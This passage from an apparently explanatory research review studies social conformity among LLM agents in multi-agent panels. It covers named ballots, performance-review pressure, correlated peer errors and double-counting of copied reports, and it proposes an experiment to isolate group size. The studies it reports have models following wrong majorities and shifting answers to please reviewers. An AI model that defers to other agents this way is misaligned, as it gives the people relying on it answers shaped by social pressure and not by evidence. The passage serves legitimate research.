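| The model would keep working with these peers | 4 of 6 |
| The peers had inspected the room | 5 of 6 |

Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of them. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a named ballot but conformed much more when its performance review was at stake. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed every time under a named ballot, so the researchers couldn't measure any further increase from continuing relationships.

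They also invented a record of past discussions in which the group had backed one speaker. Four models then followed that speaker more often. When another speaker wore the same colour of shirt as the popular one, three models followed that other speaker more often, one did so less often, and two never conformed.

These changes fit the researchers' definition of normative conformity, but the models may also have inferred what the prompt's author wanted. Mentioning a performance review can imply that agreeing is part of the job.

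Bito and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 70B to see whether normative and informational conformity work differently inside a model. At each layer (a successive step in the model's calculation), they recorded the internal state just before the model produced its vote. They subtracted the state under a secret ballot from the state under a named one, and did the same for uninformed and informed peers. They then compared the directions of the two differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

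The similarity was negative up to about layer 25. In later layers, each difference kept a fairly steady direction of its own, and the two directions became much more similar in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of conformity may involve different mechanisms.

The evidence for this is weak. One sentence is about ballots and the other is about a room, and they appear in different parts of the prompt, so they would probably produce different internal states even if neither affected the vote. The comparison needs control sentences that change the wording as much but don't affect the vote. Changing the internal states directly and checking whether the vote changes would be a stronger test.

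A prompt that implies the target should follow the group can't by itself produce a size effect if its wording is the same at every size, but it could make the effect steeper. Ko and colleagues told their target to base its answer on its peers' responses. If a target interprets that as an instruction to follow the majority, it will change its answer when the persuaders become the majority.

### Reasonable updating, and copies that count as sources

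Agreement among more peers can be better evidence, so a target that responds to it may be reasoning well. This depends on whether the peers reached their answers separately, and copies of one model often haven't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models also tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer, share a base architecture or are more accurate.

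Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether models correctly allow for the dependence between reports from the same source. Each model estimated the probability of a yes-or-no fact from six reports, three from each of two sources. Every report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another, so the researchers could calculate the exact answer. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from the same source are worth, and how many Claude Haiku 5.5 in effect counted them as.

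| Correlation between reports from one source | Exact value | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Haiku treated three copies as almost three separate reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly every case, while GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. The best models can therefore discount dependent evidence, at least when the prompt gives them the numbers, but an agent in a real panel isn't told how correlated its peers' errors are.

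Without those numbers, models use rougher cues. In Metales and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the false claims when three identical reports came from three outlets and none when they came from one outlet. A note that all three were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to how often Llama 3.2 or phi4 accepted the claims. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, although it had accepted 64% after a single report. If it had counted the three copies as one report, it should have stayed near 64%, so the note seems to have worked as a warning.

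The models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* adjusted in the wrong direction. They followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when the prompt described the peers as members of their own model family, and 6.9% when it described them as GPT models. Peers from the same family are more likely to share the target's blind spots, so their agreement should count for less. (The rate was 13.3% with no labels. Only the drop for GPT peers was statistically significant.)

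Treating dependent reports as independent causes larger errors as groups grow. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated a growing number of reports from one underlying source. A reader that assumed the reports were independent became increasingly overconfident, while one that allowed for the dependence stayed well calibrated.

The size effect is real even if the target is updating reasonably, because the peers do change its answer. But a reasonable target should respond to the number of independent peers rather than the total number, so twenty copies of one bad agent should persuade it hardly more than one does.

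### An experiment that would isolate size

The three groups proposed earlier (A, B and C in the table below) separate the effect of number from the effect of share, but the smallest group also has the shortest prompt. Adding neutral text can fix that if some of it comes from peers and some has no speaker. A neutral peer might post that it hasn't looked at the question yet, and the text with no speaker might be a notice about the meeting room. Every message should have the same number of tokens.

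| Cell | Persuaders | Neutral peers | Notices with no speaker | Persuader share | Messages in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 4 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% | 8 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 0 | 25% | 8 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 8 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 8 |

The short and full versions of A differ only in length. Comparing A with B still tests the effect of share, and comparing A with C still tests the effect of number, but the prompts in each comparison are now the same length.

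Cell D is the fourth group needed to test the earlier formula, s × k^t / (N − 1)^u. The steps from A to D and from B to C both double the number of persuaders in a group of fixed size, so they should give the same t. The steps from A to B and from D to C both double the number of peers, so they should give the same u. If the two values of t or the two values of u differ, the formula doesn't describe that model.

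Researchers would run each cell with several kinds of persuader message:

- a bare answer
- one argument in different words
- a different argument from each persuader
- the same different arguments with no speakers attached

If four persuaders are more effective than two only when their arguments differ, the effect comes from the extra evidence. If the gain is just as large when the arguments are presented without speakers, the group isn't needed. The prompt could also describe the persuaders as copies of one model that read the same document, or as separate models with separate sources. A sensible target would respond less to the copies, and the difference should grow with the number of persuaders.

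The questions should be new, and the prompt shouldn't mention a study or a psychological experiment. When alone, the target should give the persuaders' answer perhaps 10% to 50% of the time, which leaves room for persuasion to raise that rate. Researchers would measure that baseline with the same final wording, once with nothing added and once with eight neutral messages, since neutral text can change answers too. They would shuffle the messages and the answer options in each trial, using the same set of shuffles in every cell where possible.

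Commercial models' probabilities are often unavailable, so researchers would have to estimate them by asking each question repeatedly, as Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did. With 100 trials per question, the standard error of the difference between two cells is about 7 percentage points when answers are split almost evenly, so researchers would need to average over many questions. Forty questions in five cells would take 20,000 answers per model for each kind of message, which is affordable even for current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Shao and colleagues collected 57,600 answers from four commercial models for $99.45, though longer prompts would cost more.

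A companion test could remove the extra text by describing the group in one sentence, as Banerjee and Moghaddas did. The prompt stays the same length when "Two of your four peers accept the claim" is changed to "Two of your eight peers accept the claim". If a model responds to the numbers in that sentence but not to the same numbers of actual messages, it can use group size as information but may lose track of it in a longer discussion.
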